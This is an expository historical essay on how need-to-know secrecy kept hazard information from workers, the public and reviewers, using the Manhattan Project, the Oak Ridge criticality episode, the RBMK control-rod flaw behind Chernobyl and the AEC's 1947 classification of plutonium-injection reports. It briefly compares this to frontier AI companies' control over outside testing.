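# Compartmentalized secrecy and who gets to review technological hazards

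## Need-to-know secrecy and independent review

Compartmentalization divides a project's knowledge into parts so that people cleared for one part do not learn about the others. It follows the need-to-know rule, under which a person receives only the information that someone in charge judges necessary for an assigned task. Secret weapons programmes rely on both.

The practice also affects safety. Hazard information, meaning information about the harm a dangerous technology may do to workers, users or the public, is often in the same documents as information about how to build it, and known to the same people. Keeping the design secret can easily keep the hazards secret too. Most of the historical evidence on this problem comes from the nuclear programmes of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The problem has come up again with frontier AI companies, the developers of the most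 capable general-purpose AI models, which keep much of what they know about those models confidential and largely choose which outsiders may test them.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with civilians, although people often credit the Army with inventing it. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the National Defense Research Committee, a government body of mostly civilian scientists founded in June 1940, adopted compartmentalization to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later said that such rigid compartments had not been needed, though they had probably made officers more willing to share their own secrets.

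The Army took over the atomic work in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it from that autumn, applied the rule to almost everything. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the regulations. People could have only the information they needed for their jobs, and employees were to work in small teams that did not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up plant blueprints so that no single reader could tell what the whole plant was for, told equipment makers not to manufacture and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

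The project's remote, fenced sites helped keep it secret. It designed its bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and produced plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), the FBI checked each worker's background, every worker signed a pledge of silence, and badge colours showed how much each worker was allowed to know. At Oak Ridge, even twelve-year-olds had badges. Nobody travelled between sites without Groves's permission. Censors read all mail going in and out of Los Alamos, and when the physicist Richard Feynman sent his wife puzzles in code, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop.

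Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it was good management, because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. The Army wanted to keep Germany and Japan ignorant of the bomb and to use it with maximum surprise. Secrecy also protected the project from its own government. According to *Loose Talk*, historian of science Steven Shapin's (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the project's leaders feared that elected politicians who learned about the bomb might judge it a waste of money and cut it off.

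The best-known exception was the colloquium at Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, persuaded Groves that rapid technical progress depended on letting scientists talk freely across specialities. The leaders of the research divisions met regularly to share problems, results and suggestions. This freedom applied only inside the laboratory. Participants could catch one another's mistakes, but they all worked for the project and none could raise concerns outside it.

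### How strictly the rule held

Scientists wrote much of the early criticism of Groves, and the historian Stanley Goldberg thought they had misjudged him. A Library of Congress profile of Goldberg, Isenstein's *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (1995), reports his view that Groves was a genius at organization who split an enormous job into manageable pieces and put them back together. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) writes that Groves considered the scientists' contributions crucial but also saw them as one component among many. If Goldberg is right, the compartments were partly a way of running a project that employed some 160,000 people at its peak, and the physicists' complaints reflect the experience of only one part of it.

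In practice the rule was more flexible for people of high rank than for those below them. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, head of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what their two laboratories could tell each other. The agreement named the individuals who could exchange information and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors and the timetable. When work required an exchange that no agreement covered, project leaders applied to Groves or his district engineer for special permission. By contrast, officials gave workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of what the plant did. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, a figure Shapin repeats.

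Information still leaked, and the need-to-know rule seems to have most restricted the people who meant to obey it. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) draws on a then newly declassified volume of the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information. Most of the cases seem to have been accidental. In one, agents traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium-235 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, deliberately passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, but Groves's security forces caught no spies there, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015).

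Several scientists thought compartmentalization did too much harm. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that a bomb was possible, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the project in recognizing that it could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Szilard was angry, and the eighteen months is his own estimate, but James Franck, who conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting, also spoke of wasted talent and lost time. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because the policy depressed him.

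The complaints that the National Counterintelligence Center collects are about delay, efficiency and morale, and none concerns danger to workers or neighbours. This may be because scientists notice when a missing number stops their work, whereas workers who lack a warning can carry on unaware until there is an accident. Quist does mention an allegation that compartmentalization nearly led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at Oak Ridge.

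### Restricted Data

The U.S. Congress continued wartime atomic secrecy in peacetime through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called "restricted data". This category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. It excluded only data that the Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

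Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists. Quist points out that this holds even if a private person with no government connection produces it. Such a person could in principle work out something he had no right to possess. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies already printed.

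The Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would see the data through a Commission contract or licence. Passing the data on with intent to help a foreign nation was punishable by up to twenty years in prison, and if the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend the death penalty.

An early version of the bill tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technology, but nobody could find the dividing line. The Act also does not treat information about hazards separately. A finding about the health of plutonium workers could fall under the definition if it revealed something about production. The Commission, which produced the plutonium and had the power to set the safety standards, would then decide whether to release the finding. In *secret science*, the physicist John Manley of Los Alamos counted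 biology and medicine among the fields in which considerable portions were advancing under legal secrecy.

Congress replaced the law in 1954, when American industry wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new test for release was whether publication posed an "undue risk", which left more room for judgement. The 1954 Act also named public understanding as a reason to spread information and required the Commission to keep reviewing what it could declassify. From 1955 businesses could apply for permits to see Restricted Data that had civil uses. But the definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, the data were still classified from the moment they were created, and the Commission still controlled them. Congress broke up the Commission only in 1974, largely to separate the regulation of commercial nuclear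 energy from its promotion.

### What makes a review independent

Independent review of a hazard is examination by people whom the programme did not select, does not control and cannot silence. It depends on four conditions:

- access to the evidence, including measurements, designs, accident records and the site itself
- competence to interpret that evidence
- freedom from the programme's control over the reviewers' pay, careers and security clearances
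- freedom to publish what they find

A review can meet one or two of these and still be worth very little. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumours of waste, refused to approve the War Department's funds without more information. Officials had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943, but in May 1945 he and four colleagues from the House Appropriations Committee spent two days there, guided by Groves and the district engineer. They went home convinced that the government had spent the money well. They had some access, but the programme arranged the tour. They were judging a budget, and nothing in the National Counterintelligence Center's account indicates that anyone asked about radiation.

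The scientists at Los Alamos knew a great deal but could say very little. According to Slate's *A new chilling secret about the Manhattan Project* (2023), declassified documents show that Groves misled Congress and the public about the effects of radiation, at first out of ignorance and later deliberately, and that some of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer, kept quiet about it.

The conditions can also conflict. A cleared reviewer, an outsider with legal access to secret information, usually gets that access by accepting limits on what he may publish. An embedded evaluator, who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff, may have to accept similar limits.

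Secrecy can exclude several groups of possible reviewers. Workers in other compartments are closest to the hazard and may be the first to see something odd, but they cannot recognize it as odd if they do not know what the process is. Outside scientists may be competent to review the hazard but lack the data. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing about atomic energy or about a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium, so outsiders had little information and no easy way to raise questions in print.

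Regulators and legislators can stop a programme only if they know it exists. Groves applied his rule to members of Congress too, and as the bomb neared completion he counted seven whom the project had officially informed. Harry Truman learned the secret only after he became president. Shapin quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1953 that the people who influence policy can hardly outnumber those who have the information to act.

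The people exposed to a hazard have the strongest reason to ask questions about it, and they often hold evidence in their own bodies and on their own farms. Around Hanford, the Army let local newspapers report that it was taking land and moving families off, as long as they did not reveal why. Residents could read about the project every week and still have no reason to wonder whether the air or milk was safe.

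### Radiation in brief

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting atoms. Isotopes of an element differ in the number of neutrons in their nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus of the isotope uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in *The top-secret laboratory*, describes criticality as the point at which this chain reaction keeps itself going. The smallest amount of material that can reach it is the critical mass, which depends on the material's shape and surroundings. Water slows neutrons and makes them better at splitting uranium-235, so a wet container can reach criticality with much less uranium than a dry one. A reactor holds the reaction steady, while a bomb brings the material together so fast that the reaction releases a lot of energy before the device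 blows itself apart.

A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, also joins light nuclei, usually the heavy hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. This takes so much heat and pressure that designers use a fission bomb to set it off. Fusion releases very fast neutrons, which can split uranium-238, the common isotope that slower neutrons rarely split. A jacket of uranium-238 therefore adds a lot of explosive power and radioactive debris.

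Fallout is radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion. Most of the danger comes from fission products, the fragments of split atoms. An explosion close to the ground also sucks up soil, and the heavier grains come down within hours, mostly downwind. Large explosions push the finest particles into the stratosphere, where they may circle the globe for months or years. Rain washes fallout out of the air unevenly, so one valley can receive far more than the next. Reactors and plutonium plants produce many of the same isotopes and can release them without a nuclear explosion.

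Two fission products matter especially for health. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays every eight days (its half-life), so almost none is left to measure after about three months. It lands on pasture, passes through cows into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer. Small children are most at risk. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years. The body treats it much like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth, where it irradiates the marrow for years. A tooth can therefore preserve a record of what a child ate and drank.

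Units of activity measure how fast a radioactive material decays. One becquerel is one decay per second, and one curie, the older unit, is 37 billion decays per second. Units of dose measure the radiation a body absorbs. One gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram, and equals 100 rads. The sievert, equal to 100 rems, adjusts the dose for the biological harm that different kinds of radiation do. Older records often use the roentgen, which measures ionization in air and for gamma rays comes to roughly one rad in soft tissue. People receive on average two or three thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources, while a sudden dose of around four gray to the whole body kills about half of those who get no treatment. Activity does not convert directly into dose. Estimating a downwind family's dose from the number of curies a plant released also requires knowing where the wind went,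 what the family ate and how long they spent outdoors.

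## Hazard warnings that did not reach operators: Oak Ridge and the RBMK reactor

In 1944, workers at Oak Ridge were learning to purify uranium-235 without knowing that it could start a chain reaction in their tanks and bottles. Physicists at Los Alamos knew, but Groves's secrecy rules kept them from passing it on. A visiting physicist noticed the danger by chance, and his colleagues corrected it. The designers of the RBMK, a Soviet power reactor, knew that its emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not. Soviet engineers measured the fault in late 1983 and had still not corrected it when Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986.

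### How water lowers the critical mass

Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at more than 10,000 kilometres per second. At that speed they rarely split the uranium-235 nuclei they pass, and most escape from a small lump of metal before they split one. Water slows neutrons because it is full of hydrogen. A hydrogen nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron, so a neutron that hits one loses about half its energy on average. After about twenty collisions it is moving at roughly two kilometres per second, and the next uranium-235 nucleus it meets is several hundred times more likely to split.

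A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 metal goes critical at about 50 kilograms. Less than one kilogram can be enough if the uranium is dissolved in water and the container is surrounded by more water. The solution may be harmless in a long thin pipe, because so many neutrons escape through the sides, but can go critical when somebody drains it into a round tank. It then heats up and bubbles rather than exploding like a bomb. The heat and bubbles usually stop the reaction, but by then the burst of radiation may have given a fatal dose to anyone standing beside the tank.

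Accidents of this kind did happen later. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a table of American cases, lists one in Idaho in January 1961, when a uranium nitrate solution with 8 kilograms of uranium-235 in 40 litres of water passed from a safely shaped vessel into an unsafe one. Even the experimenters at Los Alamos misjudged the effect of water on 4 June 1945, when it seeped between half-inch uranium cubes they had stacked into a rough ball of 35 kilograms and set off a chain reaction.

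### Segrè's visit to Oak Ridge

Feynman told the Oak Ridge story in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years after the war. Although Los Alamos had sent instructions, the plant kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, decided he had to go and watch. The Army objected because it wanted to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They saw no reason not to, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

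The workers had no way to answer. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in October 1943, worked with uranium under the codename "Tuballoy" and faced prison if he called it anything else, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006). Segrè had come because of a chemistry problem, and nobody had sent him to look for hazards.

The Army had considered the danger, but with incomplete information. By Feynman's account, the only figure officers had from Los Alamos was roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which he recalled as "20 kilograms or whatever it was". They reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material, but they did not know that water lowers the amount needed for a chain reaction. Their first reaction to Segrè's question was to complain that he had upset people by letting information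 in.

Oppenheimer then telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where the uranium would collect and how concentrated it would be. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with both sets of results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had seen boxes piled in one room but had missed another pile on the other side of the wall, which neutrons could pass through.

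The remedies were simply to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel in charge wanted him to give the safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not follow rules they did not understand. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him for this purpose, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes and then agreed.

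After the lecture, Oak Ridge set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant. When Feynman came back a few months later, they showed him blueprints he could not read. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to learn whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and realized he had found a flaw. They could recognize it only because they now knew what a build-up of uranium would do, though Feynman told the story as a joke about luck.

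### How far Feynman's account can be checked

Other sources are consistent with Feynman's account. OSTI's *Richard Feynman*, a profile from the US Energy Department's information office, confirms that he led a group of four and that his first task was calculations on uranium hydride. Hydrogen slows neutrons in that compound, as it does in a solution, so he was a sensible person to ask. His description of Oak Ridge working with tiny experimental amounts also fits the timing. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), Los Alamos received its first pure material in quantities above 100 grams only in late 1944, and for some time it did not have enough to reach criticality. Anyone who wanted safe limits before then had to calculate them.

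Oak Ridge later developed its own expertise. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, describes a research group that Dixon Callihan set up in late 1945 to find safe masses and volumes for the gaseous diffusion plant. Louis Slotin of Los Alamos taught him to bring fissile material together by hand. That experience led Callihan to design a facility with remote controls behind shielding. This history agrees with Feynman's memory that Oak Ridge learned to do the work itself, but it does not prove that his lecture was the cause.

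Feynman is the only source for the conversations, and he liked a good story. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" is too strong, since the accident table lists no physical damage from either the Idaho or the Los Alamos accident. His remark that water cuts the amount needed to a tenth, "no, a hundredth", is more accurate, as the modern figures with and without water differ by a factor of about sixty. Quist reports, as an allegation, a near-accident at Oak Ridge that may be this episode.

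### The RBMK's control rods

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet case comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it for the IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had searched the design documents. The commission worked for the Soviet safety regulator, which had an interest in blaming the designers, but the commission also called the earlier regulators lax.

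In the RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and water flows past the fuel to carry off the heat. Because the graphite does the slowing, the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing some neutrons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explained in 1986 that where the water boils into steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, the reaction speeds up, and the extra heat makes more steam. In most other water-cooled reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

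Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction, and power rises when it is positive. Engineers often express it in units of beta, the small share of neutrons (well under one per cent) that appear seconds after a nucleus splits. These late neutrons make a reactor slow enough to control. Above one beta, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that losing the cooling water would add two beta at first and then shut the reactor down. Later calculations, the earliest from 1980, showed that it would add five beta and that the reactor would not shut down.

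Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Most of them hung from above, each with a length of graphite attached below the absorber. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. The graphite kept water out of the space the absorber had left, so that pulling the rod had more effect. But when the rod started down again, the graphite displaced the water at the bottom of the core, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. At 0.4 metres per second, this took about three seconds.

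One rod doing this made little difference, but it was dangerous when nearly all of them started from the top together. Operators tracked the number of rods still inserted as the "operating reactivity margin", which counts partly inserted rods as fractions. According to the studies that Shteynberg's commission cited, an emergency shutdown at a margin of 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly. At 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than one beta in the first six seconds. At 7 rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

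The original plan did not have this fault. A 1965 draft had absorbers seven metres long, which would have covered the whole core, and 68 rods reserved for emergencies. The final design had five-metre absorbers and 21 emergency rods, later increased to 24. The designers also rejected the usual principle of dropping the rods quickly at every alarm, because suddenly losing such a large power station would disturb the electricity grid.

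### Leningrad, Ignalina and the people who knew

Several organizations divided responsibility for the RBMK. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, was in charge of the reactor's design. The chief design engineer's institute drew up the design, and the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy supervised the science. A separate Ministry of Power was to run the plants. The state committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building until 1984.

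On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, released radioactive material. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had caused a fuel channel to fail. The weapons ministry appointed a commission, whose members, according to Shteynberg, understood that the reactor's design was the cause. Their resolution of May 1976 addressed the reactivity that steam could add and the need to shut the reactor down faster. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster emergency system, but the RBMK plants got one only after Chernobyl. Nobody told the people in charge of running the plants what had happened at Leningrad.

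Operators did get a new rule after the accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal, they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below a margin of 26 rods, and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and the other plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly through a very large core.

Engineers found the rod effect in experiments in November and December 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. INSAG mentions only Ignalina in its own text, but Shteynberg's commission says engineers also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The designers may have known earlier, since the commission dates one proposed remedy, pushing shortened rods in from below during a shutdown, to February 1977. Most plants, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never adopted that remedy.

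The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous. It proposed redesigning the rods, analysing the reactor's behaviour in accidents, and meanwhile limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw. In 1984 the chief design engineer's organization told all RBMK plants that it intended to allow at most 150 fully withdrawn rods and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It never imposed the limit. The limit was also badly thought out, because a reactor could have met it with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

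### What the Chernobyl operators had to go on

The operators had been given a minimum margin of 15, but according to the commission, staff had "no idea" that the margin determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. The operating procedures did not list it among the important parameters, no gauge showed it directly, and no alarm sounded when it fell too low. A computer about 50 metres from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The designers had not calculated how steam affected the reactor below half power and had set no minimum power for running it.

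On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test. Shortly after midnight, the power fell almost to nothing. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up, and the operators pulled out more control rods to raise the power. They settled at 200 megawatts of heat, although they had planned to test at 700. Engineers later calculated that the margin was then eight rods. The test began at 01:23:04, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. According to later calculations, the power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds.

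Some doubt remains about what began the surge. Nuclear Engineering International gives two explanations, that the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core or that the falling rods started it. Shteynberg's commission favoured the rods because it found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button. INSAG thought the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but did not think it mattered much which of several known weaknesses came last.

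INSAG still maintained some of its criticism of the operators. The operators had broken the 15-rod rule for hours the previous day and again that night, and had changed the test plan on the spot. With so many rods withdrawn so far, the emergency system would have been weak even without the graphite. The commission thought staff who understood the danger might have behaved differently, which is plausible but impossible to test.

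Feynman would probably have recognized the problem, since he had told the colonel that people do not obey rules they cannot make sense of. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, thought explanation was irrelevant. He had reason to blame the reactor, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison. INSAG had criticized how close the cooling water was to boiling. Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International that operators could not avoid this condition, and that if the reactor could explode in it, the only answer was to ban the reactor's operation. His point applies to the rods too. Better instructions would have helped the operators, but the shutdown button could still have sped up the reaction.

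### Secrecy or ordinary failure

Deliberate concealment explains some of the failure to warn operators. After the Leningrad accident, officials blamed a defective part while a commission inside the weapons ministry was discussing the reactor's design. The sources do not show who decided to keep the findings from the plants or why. INSAG mentions only a lack of communication between operating organizations and does not list secrecy among the broader causes.

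There is better evidence of concealment after the explosion. By early June 1986, about six weeks after the accident, the Soviet government's investigators had reports of defects in the reactor's design, and officials had announced the main technical fixes, including keeping almost every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Yet when Soviet experts presented the accident to the IAEA in Vienna that August, they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods. INSAG found their account plausible and based its first report on it. Analysts who then tried to reproduce the surge had difficulty explaining it by steam alone, and some, apparently in the West, proposed that the rods had added reactivity. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987.

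Concealment explains much less about the period from 1983 to the accident, when knowledge of the rod effect could have prevented it. The chief design engineer's organization wrote to every RBMK plant about the effect. According to INSAG, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Poor science made this belief easier to hold, because Soviet computing was far behind and models able to simulate the core in three dimensions first appeared shortly before the accident. Money also played a part, because getting more energy out of each load of fuel made the steam effect worse.

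In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a booster seal failed, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way hazards can disappear from view without anyone classifying them. According to Psych Safety's summary, the division of labour, the splitting up of information and the barriers between work groups and ranks are enough to hide a danger. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) connects structural secrecy with Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat an abnormal result as normal. Deliberate secrecy can make matters worse, and PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of her book, mentions a tendency towards secrecy inside NASA's separate units.

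Both ideas fit the RBMK well. Physicists at one institute had found the danger, a design institute had the power to change the rods, and another ministry's operators ran the reactors. Each group could assume that the others were handling the problem. Running with too few rods had also become ordinary. The Leningrad crew had been well below 15 rods before their accident in 1975, and the Chernobyl crew spent more than six hours at or below that level on 25 April 1986 without visible harm.

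The main obstacle at Oak Ridge was easier to remove because it was a formal rule, which one colonel could lift in five minutes. In the Soviet case, sharing the 1984 letter throughout the industry would probably not have been enough, because the plants already had it and someone still had to order new rods. Oppenheimer had forced that kind of decision at Oak Ridge by threatening to refuse responsibility for the plant's safety. The Soviet safety regulator should have been able to force the RBMK's designers to act. But it had approved the Chernobyl design in 1975, while it belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor, based on a safety report that listed none of the design's rule violations. INSAG believed that independent review would have revealed the defects. The designers had already found most of them, so reviewers would also have needed the power to keep the reactors shut until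 someone fixed the rods.

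## Medical and environmental records classified to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity

It is unclear why Soviet officials kept the Leningrad findings from the plants. American atomic officials sometimes wrote down their reasons. In 1947 they classified medical reports because the reports might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, and some of the memoranda giving those reasons survive.

Many of these papers became public through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in January 1994. Its fourteen members were all private citizens, most of them specialists in medicine, ethics, law or history. Clinton told federal agencies to give the committee any relevant document, secret or not. It identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, but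 found only fragmentary data for most of them. Its final report appeared in October 1995.

### A rule that also protected prestige

The National Academies quote a 1936 Army regulation that let officers mark a document Secret if its release might seriously injure the "interests or prestige of the Nation, an individual, or any government activity". An embarrassing document could qualify even if it was of no use to an enemy. ACHRE found that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department still had guidelines protecting the government's prestige at the start of the Cold War, alongside the new legal category of Restricted Data.

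Some advisers wanted to classify less. In November 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman told Groves that secrecy might serve the country for a while, but that disclosure would serve it better in the long run. The committee took "the long run" to mean years rather than decades.

### The Trinity readings

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded the first nuclear device, in a test called Trinity, on a bombing range in New Mexico. Scientists at Los Alamos had warned the month before that fallout could reach people outside the range. Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, and Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos, sent monitors along the roads with radiation meters. The Army kept about 150 soldiers ready to evacuate ranches and small towns.

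Nobody warned the residents, because a warning would have revealed the test. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had blown up and said it might have to move a few civilians because of gas shells. This cover story would have let officers evacuate people without mentioning a bomb.

They decided not to evacuate residents. The highest readings outside the range, about 15 to 20 roentgens an hour, came from a canyon about twenty miles away that the monitors believed was empty. They later found a family living close by. The doctors had planned to let residents accumulate tens of roentgens over two weeks before moving them, while the project's limit for its own workers was a tenth of a roentgen a day, or 1.4 in two weeks. By the doctors' estimates, no inhabited place they checked had reached the evacuation level. But those estimates covered radiation from the ground and took little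 account of fallout that people swallowed in milk or in rainwater from their roofs.

On 18 July Groves wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that no evacuation had been necessary and that radiation measurements were continuing so that the project would have data "to protect the Government's interests in case of future claims". Three days later Warren told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a strip almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any further test of this size take place at least 150 miles from the nearest inhabitants. The ranchers who might have made claims saw none of these reports or measurements, and researchers did not reconstruct the full spread of the fallout until decades later.

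### The plutonium injections

By then the project's doctors had also begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium to find a way to work out how much workers had absorbed. They could measure the plutonium in a worker's urine and faeces, but not what stayed in the body. If a patient given a known amount excreted, say, a ten-thousandth of it each day, the doctors could multiply a worker's daily output by ten thousand to estimate the amount inside.

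In 1945, the Los Alamos biochemist Wright Langham recognized a weakness in the method. Workers were most likely to inhale plutonium, but he had to assume that the body handled it the same way however it got in. Researchers have since learned that inhaled plutonium can settle differently from plutonium that enters by other routes.

According to the Nuclear Museum, eighteen people received plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947, in hospitals at Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. Doctors injected others with uranium or polonium. ACHRE concluded that nobody expected any of these patients to benefit medically.

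Hospitals differed in what they told the patients injected with plutonium. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, hospitalized at Oak Ridge after a car accident. A doctor who claimed to have injected him later said Cade had not consented. At Chicago, an investigator recalled telling patients that the substance would not necessarily help them but might help others. ACHRE thought this was misleading because it implied they might benefit. According to a second-hand account from California, doctors there compared the injection to substances used to control growth. One of the California patients was a young Australian boy whose family had brought him to San Francisco for bone cancer treatment. At Rochester, the evidence suggests that none of the patients knew they were in an experiment that could not help them.

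The plutonium doses were too small to cause immediate illness, but they could in principle cause cancer after ten or twenty years. The Chicago doctors chose dying patients, while those at Rochester mostly chose people with chronic illnesses, partly because cancer might distort the results. One Rochester patient, a man with Addison's disease, lived until 1984. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had harmed any individual. It accepted that doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without telling them, and that the results still help to protect nuclear workers, but it judged the experiments unethical because the doctors had deceived patients and used them merely as a means to an end.

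### How the reports became secret

The first formal question was whether to release a report on two of the Chicago patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended publication because the declassification guide already allowed everything in the report. If weapons secrecy had been the only test, that should have been enough to release it.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme on 1 January 1947, and on 28 February one of its declassification officers rejected the recommendation. The officer, quoted by ACHRE, objected that the report described injections and autopsies without stating that the patients had consented, and that its "coldly scientific" tone would be poorly received by the public. The officer also warned that without proof of consent, the doctors and the government could face "a devastating lawsuit". In March the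 head of the Commission's Medical Division agreed with the public relations staff that publication would be unwise, mainly for legal reasons. He also argued that outsiders did not need the paper because they could not get plutonium to experiment with. By the end of the month the report was classified "Restricted", a low grade of secrecy unrelated to the legal category of Restricted Data.

Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission turned these objections into a general instruction on 17 April 1947, in a memorandum to the declassification office at Oak Ridge. Valtin (2012) reproduces it in *U.S. AEC document*. Haywood told staff to withhold any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to mark it Secret. The memorandum does not mention an enemy or a weapon. Staff were also to raise three reports, probably including the Chicago one,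 from Restricted to Secret, and check that no copies had reached the Commerce Department or anyone else outside the project. Haywood exempted documents about treating patients.

Declassification staff soon applied the instruction more widely than Haywood's superiors may have intended. In May the head of the office, H. A. Fidler, noted that the staff were counting routine health checks on plant workers, and accidents in which plutonium entered the body, as human experiments. One colonel thought only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

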